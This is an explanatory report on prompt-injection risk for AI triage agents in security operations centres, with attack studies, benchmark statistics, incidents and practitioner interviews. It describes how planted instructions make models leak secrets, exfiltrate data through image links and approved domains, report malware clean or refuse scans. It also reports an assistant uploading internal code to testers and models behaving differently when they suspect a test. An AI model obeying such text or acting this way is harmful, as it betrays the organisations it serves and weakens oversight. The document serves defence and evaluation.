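*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) did measure the delay. The researchers gave a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro three secrets, such as a login token, and had a second copy of the model try to extract them. The attacker sent 10 messages per round for up to 500 rounds, reading the replies and improving its best attempts. The study included more than 20,000 attacks.

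Each reply received a score from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret it revealed and the rest for revealing the chatbot's name or instructions. A score of 0.9 counted as a break.

| Defence | Attacks before a break |
|---|---|
| Filter on the user's messages | About 390 |
| Security rules in the prompt | About 490 |
| Tags that mark the user's text as data | About 840 |
| Explicit priority for the developer's instructions | About 2,470 |
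| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | About 2,770 |
| Filter on the model's replies | None in 5,000 |
| All of these together | None in 5,000 |

None of these defences had broken after the first 250 attacks. The best attack score against the one with rules at both ends was only 0.05 at that point, but it later reached 0.95. Scores typically stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped within a single round, so a short test could not show that a defence would later break. Deep and colleagues advise against trusting any test of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds. The order of the first few defences in the table may be due to chance, since each breaking point appears to come from a single campaign.

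The reply filter's perfect result is weaker than it looks. The filter blocks any reply that contains strings from the developer's instructions, and the scoring program counts a leak only if it finds such strings. A reworded or encoded secret would escape both, as the researchers acknowledge. They also describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000, but give the total as 15,000. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

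The results for the ninth configuration, which combined everything except the reply filter, partly contradict the paper's claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. This configuration leaked 23 times in 5,000 attacks, but no leak scored above 0.10, which is too low for even one secret.

A SOC can use a reply filter to protect passwords and access keys because the SOC knows which strings to look for, though it's better to keep them out of the prompt. The filter can't detect a manipulated verdict, because "benign" is also a normal reply. The attacker in this experiment also typed directly to the chatbot and read every answer, unlike someone who writes into a log and waits for a model to read it.

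### Why a product can score 98.36%

Vendors' figures look very different. The testing company SecureIQ Lab ran 19,679 attack texts against F5's AI Guardrails in early 2026 and gave the product an efficacy score of 98.36%, according to the analyst firm KuppingerCole. Neither of the studies above tested F5's product, but this score wouldn't conflict with their results even if they had.

The score describes how well the product handled a list of attacks, whereas the adaptive studies measured whether an attacker who keeps trying eventually finds an attack that works. If 98.36% were simply the share of texts blocked, a text chosen at random from the list would get through less than 2% of the time, but an attacker who sent all 19,679 would get about 323 through.

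A high score on a fixed set is still good evidence that a product stops most copied, unsophisticated attacks, and rerunning the set can show whether an update has made the product worse. But the 98.36% is a composite, so it may hide a low score in one category. If it were the average of ten equally weighted categories of attack, a product could reach it by blocking every attack in nine categories and only 83.6% in the tenth. KuppingerCole advises buyers to ask for results by category, false-positive rates, tests on agents and repeated validation.

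### How much a clean test proves

Suppose that each attack on a system succeeds with probability p and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no successes in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A system that fails in 1% of trials (p = 1%) has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing 300 trials (n = 300) without a failure. So 300 clean trials rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit at this confidence level is 3 / n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials.

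An attacker's chance of success grows with repeated tries, just as a detector's false alarms accumulate. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A SOC could therefore see no successful attacks in 300 trials and still face an attacker who is more likely than not to succeed within 100 tries. When the attack goes through a web server's log, 100 tries may take only 100 requests.

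Running 30 texts ten times each doesn't provide 300 independent trials, because a text that fails once will probably fail again. Attackers' tries aren't independent either. In a 2025 test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the tries had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The model was probably much harder to fool in some situations than in others, so extra tries in the harder situations achieved little.

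An attacker who learns can succeed more often in later tries than in earlier ones. Kurakin and colleagues' strongest attacker broke Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 tries, and in another 21 within the next 170. A test report should therefore give the measured success rate for each number of tries that the SOC considers realistic, instead of calculating it from the rate for a single try.

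### Results for current models

AI companies publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Many use a benchmark by Gray Swan, which collects attacks from public contests. These are the reported chances of at least one success in 15 tries:

| Model | Set of 1,130 attacks | Set of 1,810 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
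| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

The left-hand figures come from Anthropic's tests, as reported in The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The right-hand figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the larger set, so the 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra aren't directly comparable. Opus 5 is probably still more resistant, since its rate was a tenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's on the same attacks, while GPT-6 Astra's was about a third.

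The number of tries makes a large difference even for these models. With a single try, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of individual attempts to plant instructions in outside content. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent tries would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

Software around the model also helps. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without extra safeguards. With a scanner for incoming text and a separate check on risky actions, no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios. By the 3 / n rule, this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

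The Gray Swan attacks are a fixed collection, and Kurakin and colleagues argue that results on it understate the danger. Recent Gemini models and some Claude models score below 1% on attacks from these contests. Kurakin and colleagues therefore built an attacker from 16 cooperating agents, which share notes and have 320 tries between them. They turned off Google's protections outside the model. With Gemini 4 Argon running the agents, the attacks succeeded in this share of the scenarios:

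| Model under attack | Within 150 tries | Within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

The last three are open models, which a SOC might choose in order to keep its logs in-house. The SOC would then need to rely much more on restrictions outside the model.

The results depended heavily on the attacker's strength. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the agents instead, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all or nearly all of the scenarios for 150 tries. A SOC that tested only with this attacker could have recorded no failures, and the statistics of clean trials would not have helped, because they apply only to the attacker in the test. For the same reason, an automated attacker from last year isn't enough to test a current system.

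Readers can also draw different conclusions from the same system card. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. Researchers quoted in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* consider this headline result too reassuring. They point out that the card also shows Mythos 5 and its safeguards becoming less effective at blocking injections.

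A newer difficulty is that models increasingly express suspicion that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 did so more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model may be more careful when its input looks like a test than it would be in real use. A SOC can make its tests harder to recognise by using the production prompt and real tools, and by hiding a few planted texts in a full day of ordinary logs.

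## Evidence from deployed systems and incidents

Incidents show which checks have failed in practice but not how often. A red team can count its successful and failed attacks, but real attackers publish neither number. The best-documented cases involve office assistants, coding tools and malware scanners rather than agents that triage SOC alerts.

### Planted instructions on the public web

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), published in April, describes a search of the public web for indirect prompt injections. Google used Common Crawl, an archive that copies 2–3 billion pages each month, and searched it in three steps:

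1. Software looked for well-known phrases, such as orders to ignore instructions or sentences beginning "if you are an AI".
2. Google's Gemini model judged the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page.
3. People reviewed the results.

The phrase search alone would have been useless, because most of the pages it found were harmless. Many were research papers, blog posts and security articles that quoted injections to explain them.

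Most of the remaining texts weren't dangerous either. Some were pranks, such as an invisible instruction to change the assistant's tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context or promote their business. Others wanted to keep AI agents away, and one lured agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few texts were meant to steal data, and several contained commands to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google thought these commands were unlikely to work, and rarely saw the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

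Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious texts in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 texts to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The scan finds only wording that the search recognises, on pages that Common Crawl can copy, which leaves out most social media. Google counted planted texts but didn't measure how many models read or obeyed them. The study is decent evidence of growing interest among attackers, but it reveals little about the emails and log entries through which they usually reach a SOC.

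### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an employee's emails and documents. Researchers at the company Aim Security made it public in June 2025. They had found that an outsider could extract private data by sending a single email, without the employee clicking on anything. Three checks wrongly let the attack through, and a fourth was missing:

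1. **The detector passed the email.** The instructions were meant for Copilot, but the attacker addressed them to the employee and never mentioned an AI.
2. **No check kept outsiders' text away from private material.** When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the retriever fetched the email along with internal documents.
3. **The link filter passed the answer.** The email told Copilot to put private data into the web address of an image. Microsoft's software removed links to outside sites, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
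4. **The list of approved domains passed the image.** The browser loaded images automatically, though only from approved domains. One approved Microsoft address would fetch content from any other site on request, so it forwarded the data to the attacker.

A better detector might have stopped this email, but the attacker could have reworded it to avoid detection. Refusing to load images in answers would have prevented data from leaking through them, whatever the email said. Google took a similar approach when it stopped showing clickable links in Gemini's log summaries.

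Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers. Cohesity, a data-security company, nevertheless lists it among the confirmed production exploits of 2025. The product was in production, but only the researchers are known to have exploited the flaw.

### An approved domain as the way out

Testers at Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, also extracted data through an approved domain. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, they attacked a client's internal assistant that managed code repositories. They convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. The assistant copied sensitive internal code and uploaded it to that repository.

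The company had approved GitHub as a domain, so the domain check passed. But anyone can open a GitHub account, and the check evidently didn't distinguish the company's accounts from the testers'. A policy engine could have done so with a rule permitting uploads only to named accounts. The assistant also took the testers' word that somebody had authorised the test. In the log experiments, comparing each change with an official approval record stopped every attack of this kind. Keeping untrusted documents away from the planner would probably not have helped, because the testers seem to have given the assistant its instructions directly.

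A flaw in the coding tool Cursor shows the same weakness in a list of approved commands. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) explains that an attacker could tamper with the environment where commands run, so that a harmless command such as `git branch` delivered the attacker's code. The list made the attack easier because Cursor ran approved commands without asking for confirmation.

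The March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) includes a case closer to SOC work. Testers sent malicious web code to a customer-service chatbot, which sanitised it correctly. They then asked the chatbot to summarise the application's log. The log held the original code, and the chatbot loaded it into an automated browser, which gave the testers access to other cloud resources. The company had checked the text when it entered through the chat but not when it came back through the log. A prompt-injection detector might also have missed the code, because it contained no instructions for the model.

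Mandiant's tests are also relevant to designs that rely on labels. Mandiant vice-president Jurgen Kutscher described AI systems in which an attacker could change the classification of data and so get around software that blocks leaks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns* (2026). A system like FIDES would fail the same way if an attacker could relabel a private file as public.

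### Malware that addresses the scanner

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) covers Google's findings about a criminal group that hides malware in software packages. Google calls the group UNC6780, and it is also known as TeamPCP. In March 2026 the group poisoned LiteLLM, a package that many AI agents use to reach language models. The poisoned version was available for three hours, and Help Net Security counts nearly 47,000 downloads in that time.

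Some of the group's later malware contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. Google thinks these were probably meant to make an AI-based scanner refuse the file before reaching the malicious code further down. The September edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) also lists prompt injection against scanners and coding assistants among more than half a dozen methods the group used. These accounts show that attackers have tried this, but they give no success rate.

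Zscaler attributes the earlier waves of the self-spreading malware to UNC6780 with high confidence, but is less confident about waves after 12 May 2026, when the complete source code became public. The security company Socket found one variant, Hades, in 37 malicious files across 19 packages and then in 23 more package versions, SC Media reported.

At least one other group has had the same idea. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script asked for help building a nuclear weapon. Comments don't affect what a script does, so it was there only for a reader. ESET also collects variations by other attackers:

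- Packages in the Hades campaign contained forged system instructions, and one text told the model to report the package as clean.
- Another package repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times, apparently to use up the amount of text the model can read before it reached the malicious part.

For the weapons requests, the important check is on the model's output. If the surrounding software treats a refusal as "nothing found", the file passes unexamined. According to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), ESET advises companies to treat a missing answer as a reason for further checks, and never to let a single model decide whether code is safe. For a triage agent, this means keeping an alert open after a refusal, an error or a timeout. The instruction to report a package as clean needs a different remedy, because the model still returns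 an answer. An ordinary malware scanner, which doesn't follow instructions, can provide a second verdict.

In March 2026, Cloudflare, which runs customers' code on its network, found similar texts aimed at its own AI auditor. Its *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) describes a later test in which researchers added reassuring comments to 100 malicious scripts and gave them to seven models. Detection fell to 53% when the comments made up less than 1% of the file, while very large numbers of comments led some models to flag the scripts again. File size mattered more. In files over 3 megabytes, the models caught only 12–18% of the malicious scripts, whatever the comments said. An attacker may therefore do better to hide malware in a large harmless library than to add reassuring comments.

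### Output that nobody checked

Models can also put false or harmful material into security work. In one case Mandiant investigated, an attacker hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant at a software company. The assistant recommended a package the attacker had poisoned. After the recommendation was accepted, the attacker stole login tokens and spread a worm through about 100 internal code repositories.

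Looking the package up in a public registry would not have helped, because the package was listed there. The attacker then poisoned a package under the company's own name, and another employee installed it, so a list of trusted names could also have failed. Mandiant recommends checking each package's hash as well as comparing its name with an approved list.

The free software project curl, whose code transfers data in billions of devices, has had public trouble with unchecked AI output in the security reports it receives. For years it paid people who reported flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's reports looked like careless AI output, and that only about 5% of all reports described real vulnerabilities. One report from that spring named a function that didn't exist.

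Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four people for at least half an hour. When 5% of reports are real, the team reads 19 wrong ones for every real one. If three people spend half an hour on each, the wrong reports take 28.5 person-hours per real vulnerability. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

The sender did not check the report, although searching the code for the function would have taken a minute. A report that included a working demonstration would also have been much easier to confirm. People wrote some of the wrong reports themselves, and nobody can be certain which ones came from a model. Reports produced with AI can also be right. In autumn 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of suspected bugs that he had found with AI tools, and it led to about 50 fixes. Models have become much better at finding real flaws since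 then. A SOC that receives such reports should ask for evidence it can run rather than guess who wrote the text.

Some failures happen without an attacker or a false claim. Help Net Security describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, costing about $50,000. Each call may have been permissible on its own, but a limit on calls or spending would have stopped the agent much earlier.

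### The attacks missing from the record

An attack enters the public record only if somebody notices it, works out what happened and decides to publish. A list of successful attacks doesn't show how often attacks succeed, because it leaves out the total number of attempts. For example, 20 successful attacks would be a 10% success rate if attackers tried 200 times, but 0.001% if they tried 2 million times.

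The record also over-represents attacks that are easy to notice, such as a worm in 100 repositories or a package with 47,000 downloads. An attack that uses a forged note to make a triage agent close an alert is harder to notice, because its only trace is one more closed alert among thousands.

A SOC could look for such mistakes by rechecking a random sample of closed alerts, but the sample would have to be very large. If one alert in 10,000 comes from a real attack, a sample of 300 would contain 0.03 attacks on average, even if the agent had wrongly closed all of them. The SOC would have to recheck about 30,000 alerts to have a 95% chance of finding one. Planting known attacks among the live alerts is more practical, though it measures only how the agent handles those attacks.

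The way cases are selected distorts the picture further. Mandiant chose what to test according to its clients' needs, so its cases come from companies that were willing to pay for a test. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, keeps a catalogue of incidents and published flaws in AI agents. Help Net Security reports that 28 of the 53 projects OWASP tracks are coding agents. The workflow tool n8n has 57 security advisories and Claude Code has 22, but a tool can have more advisories because more people use it, more researchers examine it or its developers are more open about flaws. A small number of published attacks on SOC triage agents is therefore weak evidence that they are safe.

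### How analysts use models on ordinary days

Two studies observed models in working SOCs. The larger, Singh and colleagues' study of GPT-4 queries, covered 45 analysts at a company that monitors other organisations' systems. The analysts made 3,090 queries over ten months, or about seven each per month, so they evidently did most of their work without the model.

According to the summary in *Non-Disruptive Disruption* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues), analysts used GPT-4 mainly to make sense of commands and other technical data, not to make final decisions. This is reassuring, but 31% of the queries, roughly 960, were about commands. Analysts typically ask about a command because it looks suspicious, so attackers probably wrote some of that text. A wrong explanation could also decide a case even if the analyst never asks for a verdict. Query logs don't show whether analysts checked the answers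 or what they did next.

Hahn and colleagues took a closer look at a single SOC. Two graduate students spent six months with a company's security team, worked on real alerts for part of that time, and built an assistant together with the analysts. It had three main tools:

- **Query builder:** writes searches in the SIEM vendor's own query language, drawing on examples and investigation steps that the analysts and students had written down.
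- **Root-cause analysis:** reads an incident's alerts and logs, then proposes a cause and remedies.
- **Asset discovery:** finds machines whose security software has stopped reporting and drafts an email to the owner, which a team member reviews before it goes out.

The design included some checks. The query builder's documents came from inside the SOC, which makes source poisoning harder, and the review step keeps the model from contacting anyone by itself. Analysts who tried early versions of the root-cause tool asked for guardrails on its output. They also asked for a way to give the query builder details from alert logs, and the students added one. This saved time, but it also meant the prompt could include text written by outsiders.

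The root-cause tool was hard to test against known cases because the SOC wrote formal root-cause reports only for severe incidents, and the students had access to few of them. A SOC with few such reports can't easily compare a model's answers with its analysts' past conclusions.

With better queries, analysts also had less need to ask employees whether they recognised suspicious activity. Analysts welcomed this because waiting for replies was one of their biggest delays. However, an employee who says "that wasn't me" provides evidence that doesn't depend on the query. If the model searches the wrong column and finds nothing, an analyst who no longer asks the employee may have no other way to notice the mistake.

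A month after the students left, two of the three analysts they contacted said the tools were still in use. One said the team turned to them when needed, which suggests that the analysts hadn't become dependent on them. Hahn and colleagues judged the assistant mainly by such feedback and by whether people kept using it, but analysts can be happy with a tool that is sometimes wrong.

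## What security teams say they check

Under official guidance, security teams should test AI tools before use, guard against planted instructions and compare answers with evidence. In interviews, SOC staff mostly describe a single check, having a person review the output, and some admit they don't always do it.

### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed advice for SOCs is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026). NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence*, New Zealand's page for the same document, lists the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) among the co-authors. The guidance tells organisations to:

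- test a tool in their own environment before relying on it, with noisy data, missing information and malicious activity, because vendors' claims and demonstrations aren't enough
- add safeguards wherever logs and other evidence enter an AI system, because of prompt injection
- compare the tool's answers with evidence and context before acting on them
- require a person's approval for high-impact actions, and let the tool act alone only if the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible

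The guidance sets no acceptable error rate, so an organisation could comply with ten test cases or ten thousand. The rule about reversible actions also suits triage badly, because nobody will reopen a closed alert unless they find out that closing it was a mistake.

A companion guide on AI agents, by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies, is much stricter and recommends agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Taken literally, this would rule out most triage agents, since they read sensitive logs and can hide an attack by closing an alert. Yet the guidance for SOCs accepts automated triage as long as people oversee the high-impact decisions.

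OWASP gives more attention to sources. In its August 2026 list of the top ten risks for language-model applications, it recommends basing answers on authoritative, current sources and having the model verify claims before acting, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). This verification should use new evidence, because self-review did more harm than good in the experiments by Tsegai and colleagues.

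Prompt injection ranks first on OWASP's list because practitioners voted it there. It wouldn't make the top ten based on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so few successful attacks become public. That may be true, but incident records alone aren't enough to confirm it.

The NCSC is more sceptical of products. David C tells buyers to beware of any that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and recommends logging enough to spot an attack in progress, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. Failed tool calls are particularly useful to log, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. He also likes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a person's privileges while it processes that person's text. Strangers can't close a company's alerts, so under this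 rule a model couldn't close them while reading log entries that contain strangers' text.

Some official advice is still provisional. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC issued interim advice on agents in August 2026 that recommends isolated environments, human oversight and tightly controlled access. Formal guidance will replace it. In the US, the standards institute NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 on a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which covers the use of AI in cyber defence. According to the lawyers Farmer and Abutouq, the draft calls for human oversight of actions that involve AI, and checks on where data came from and whether anyone has altered it.

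### What SOC staff described

The 25 practitioners who spoke to Thurner and colleagues between January 2025 and April 2026 mostly described human review. One engineer said that experienced colleagues check the model's output by hand. One analyst's team requires at least two people to approve a response playbook before using it. Some suggested having a second model check the first, but mainly as an idea for the future.

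Nearly all participants named retrieval as a safeguard against invented answers, but only one reported using it. That participant's SOC apparently uses it in an assistant that trains new employees, not to check verdicts on alerts. Participants may have been repeating standard advice, since OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* also recommends retrieval from trusted databases. Many also proposed training a model on their own data, but none had done so because, they said, they lacked the data, money or expertise.

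When practitioners talked about checking inputs, they mostly worried about whether the model had enough information. One manager's model kept reporting the nightly backups as possible data theft, because its input showed large encrypted transfers at night but didn't include the fact that they were routine. About half of the participants blamed missing context like this for invented or unreliable answers. They may be partly right, but they were experts in security rather than in language models, and adding context also adds text that an attacker could have written.

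The researchers asked practitioners to rate five risks: over-reliance, invented answers, bias, leaks of private data and a decline in the model's performance over time. Practitioners rated over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output without the checking that the decision needs, as the greatest risk. The list left out prompt injection and poisoning because these are methods of attack rather than consequences of using a model. Many practitioners brought them up anyway, so the ranking doesn't show that SOC staff worry more about over-reliance than about attackers. The list may also explain why practitioners didn't suggest detectors or policy engines as countermeasures.

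A few practitioners admitted that they don't always verify a model's answers. They and their colleagues gave reasons including time pressure, exhaustion, lack of expertise and a weaker sense of responsibility when a machine is involved in the decision. One SOC manager said that people use a model every day and it works, so they skip one review, then another, until the model is making decisions that nobody agreed to let it make.

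This is more likely when the model performs well. If one in 1,000 of its verdicts is wrong and an analyst reviews 50 a day, the analyst will see a mistake about once every 20 working days. On most other days, the review will seem like a waste of time.

### How vulnerability specialists check findings

People who look for flaws in software described a wider range of checks. *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2025) surveyed 60 practitioners in 27 countries, 51 of whom had used AI tools for this work. Of those 51, 80% treated the output as a recommendation that a person must review, 14% used it only to supplement their existing methods, and 6% (about three people) let AI make decisions with little oversight.

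The researchers also asked how participants verify what language models tell them, and counted how often each method came up in the written answers.

| Method | Mentions | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review by an expert or team | 29 | Mistakes the reviewer doesn't recognise |
| Comparison with standards, such as OWASP's or NIST's | 18 | Whether this particular program has the flaw |
| Comparison with other tools or models | 17 | Flaws that the other tools can't detect |
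| Reproducing the flaw in an isolated environment | 17 | Flaws that depend on conditions missing from the test |

The counts are of mentions rather than people, so they show which methods were common but not what share of teams used each one.

"Expert review" covers very different amounts of work. One participant said the whole team reviews every output before acting on it. Another trusted an answer to a limited extent if it felt right.

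A second tool provides better evidence if it works differently from the first. A conventional code scanner applies fixed rules, so it is unlikely to report a flaw that a language model has made up. But the model may still be right when the scanner finds nothing. One participant reported that GitHub Copilot had found a login bypass that a conventional scanner had missed.

Reproducing the flaw is the strongest of these checks when it succeeds. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence, because the test machine may run a different version of the software or the tester may have tried the wrong input. One participant's team still treats any exploit it can't reproduce as a false positive, which is the same mistake as closing an alert because a search found nothing.

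Many questions in a SOC can't be tested this way. An analyst can run a suspicious file in isolation and watch what it does, but can't rerun a past login to see whether an employee or an intruder typed the password. Software specialists also had conventional tools, which they used more often than AI. Their range of checks may therefore be due more to the kind of work they do than to greater caution.

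### Whether explanations help or mislead

Many of the SOC practitioners wanted a model to show its reasoning and sources so they could verify its answer. One engineer said this was necessary for fact-checking in a critical environment. Others thought explanations could make matters worse. An analyst warned that citations aren't always reliable, and another engineer had seen models give plausible reasons for wrong answers. A reviewer who finds such an explanation convincing may check less than one who gets only an answer.

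If the model's explanation cites a particular log entry, an analyst can open the entry and check whether it supports the explanation, though even a correct citation helps only if the analyst does this. General reasoning about why the activity looks routine can't be checked in the same way.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to ask vendors how they prevent automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. It suggests looking for features that encourage analysts to question an answer. But such features may also lead analysts to question answers less, and interviews can't show which effect is larger.

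Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment in which senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, some with a model's help and some without. The researchers would vary whether the model gave reasons, citations or a confidence level. A SOC could run a small version with old alerts by giving two groups the same mixture of right and wrong verdicts, with citations for only one group. The useful measure is how many wrong verdicts each group catches without rejecting more of the right ones, rather than which version analysts say they prefer.

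### The time and skill that review needs

Suppose a model judges 1,000 alerts a day. Reviewing each judgment for five minutes would take 83 hours, more than a full day's work for ten analysts. Reviewing each for 20 seconds would take less than six hours, but that is only long enough to read the model's summary. The reviewer would then be checking whether the summary sounds reasonable, which it may even if it leaves out the attack.

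Checking a single finding can take far longer. One of the vulnerability specialists spent five hours on a flaw an AI tool had reported before concluding that it wasn't a problem. Another said waiting for access to the necessary tools often adds an hour or more.

Skipped reviews quickly reduce the value of a good reviewer. Suppose a model wrongly closes 20 out of 100 attacks, and a reviewer who examines a verdict properly spots 80% of the mistakes. If the reviewer examines every verdict, 4 attacks get through. If the reviewer examines only half of them, the number rises to 12:

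20 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 12

More than half of the SOC practitioners thought models should lean towards false positives rather than risk missing an attack. This is sensible when reviewers have time to check the extra alarms. Otherwise, the alarms add to the workload and fatigue that, according to the same practitioners, lead people to accept answers without checking them.

Some practitioners argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, although many people see models as most helpful to juniors. One security chief liked having the SIEM write queries because users needed no technical knowledge. A person without that knowledge would have no reason to question a query that searched the wrong address column and found nothing.

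Experienced staff have the same difficulty outside their own field. One red-team specialist needed to read a log from an unfamiliar Cisco wireless controller. The specialist gave the model the device's documentation and then the log, which helped a lot. Providing the documentation was a sensible precaution, but someone who can't read a log would struggle to notice what the model leaves out.

The problem may get worse over time. At one SOC, junior staff ask a model-based knowledge system questions instead of asking their seniors. This gives the seniors more time for other work, but they may lose a chance to correct a misunderstanding. One analyst compared the likely loss of skill to people forgetting how to read paper maps.

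Requiring two people to approve a decision helps if they examine the evidence separately. If both read the same misleading summary, their agreement is as weak a check as agreement between repeated runs of one model.

Reviewers also have to look for security flaws. Kholoosi and colleagues cite interviews by Klemmer and colleagues with 27 software professionals, who inspected and tested AI-written code but mostly checked whether it worked, not whether it was secure.

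### When waiting costs more than a mistake

Reviewing every action takes time, and an intruder may use that time to steal data or reach more machines. One SOC analyst argued that delay is a greater risk than a model's mistakes. If the model wrongly locks an account, an administrator can unlock it the next day. Another analyst thought automated actions were too risky. The security chiefs tended to favour automation because there are so many alerts.

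The disagreement is partly about which action the model takes. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, L the extra loss from waiting for a person, and C the cost of acting by mistake. Acting immediately is better on average if

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose that waiting for a review would add £50,000 to the damage from a real attack. If wrongly locking an account costs £100, immediate action makes sense when the probability that the attack is real is above about 0.2%. If wrongly disconnecting an important server costs £20,000, that probability has to be above about 29%.

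Automatic account locks come out ahead with these invented figures, but the calculation depends on knowing p. Models' own confidence figures are often badly wrong, and an attacker who can write to the log may be able to raise the model's estimate. The attacker might then get the model to lock out hundreds of employees, including the people who would respond to the attack. Limiting locks per hour would reduce this danger.

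The argument also doesn't justify closing alerts automatically, because leaving an alert open for another hour doesn't help an intruder. It only adds to the queue, so the reason to automate closing is to save analysts' time. A SOC could therefore let a model lock ordinary accounts immediately but require stronger evidence before the model closes an alert.

### How far to trust these accounts

People may describe the checks they are supposed to do rather than the ones they do. Thurner and colleagues warn that participants may have exaggerated how thoroughly they check a model's answers, or kept quiet about unauthorised use. The researchers promised anonymity to reduce this problem. One security chief said that employees forward company data to their private email accounts so they can put it into ChatGPT, which a survey of the company's written policies would have missed.

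The participants were volunteers who had experience with language models, and most were from Western Europe. They may be more interested in the technology than other SOC staff, and 25 interviews can't show how common any check is. The paper's tables mark a use or challenge as based on experience even if only one participant had experienced it. The conference's reviewers objected that this could make some findings look better grounded in practice than they are.

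Kholoosi and colleagues recruited participants through Freelancer.com, so staff at large or heavily regulated companies may be under-represented. The researchers rejected 7 of the 67 completed surveys, three of them because the participants had finished in about 15 minutes and written long, flawless paragraphs that looked AI-generated. The survey dates from spring 2025, and practices may have changed since.

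In the survey, 69% of AI users were satisfied, but that doesn't show that they catch the tools' mistakes. Kholoosi and colleagues also cite an earlier study of GitHub Copilot, in which many programmers preferred to use the tool even though it didn't necessarily make them faster or more successful.

Surveys of readiness have a similar weakness. In Cisco's *State of AI Security 2026*, 29% of organisations said they were prepared to secure AI agents, though Help Net Security reports the figure without a sample size. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits if companies feel unprepared. The question also measures confidence rather than testing. An organisation that has bought a detector might feel more prepared than one that has tested its agents thoroughly and found problems. The SANS survey found that only 36% of SOCs had built AI into a defined workflow. That is more concrete, but a defined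 workflow doesn't necessarily include a test or a review.

A SOC can compare what its staff say with its own records. If the software logs when analysts open the evidence and when they approve a verdict, the SOC can count how many verdicts they approved without opening the evidence. The logs don't show whether analysts who opened the evidence understood it. To measure that, the SOC could slip some verdicts it knows to be wrong into the review queue and count how many the analysts catch.
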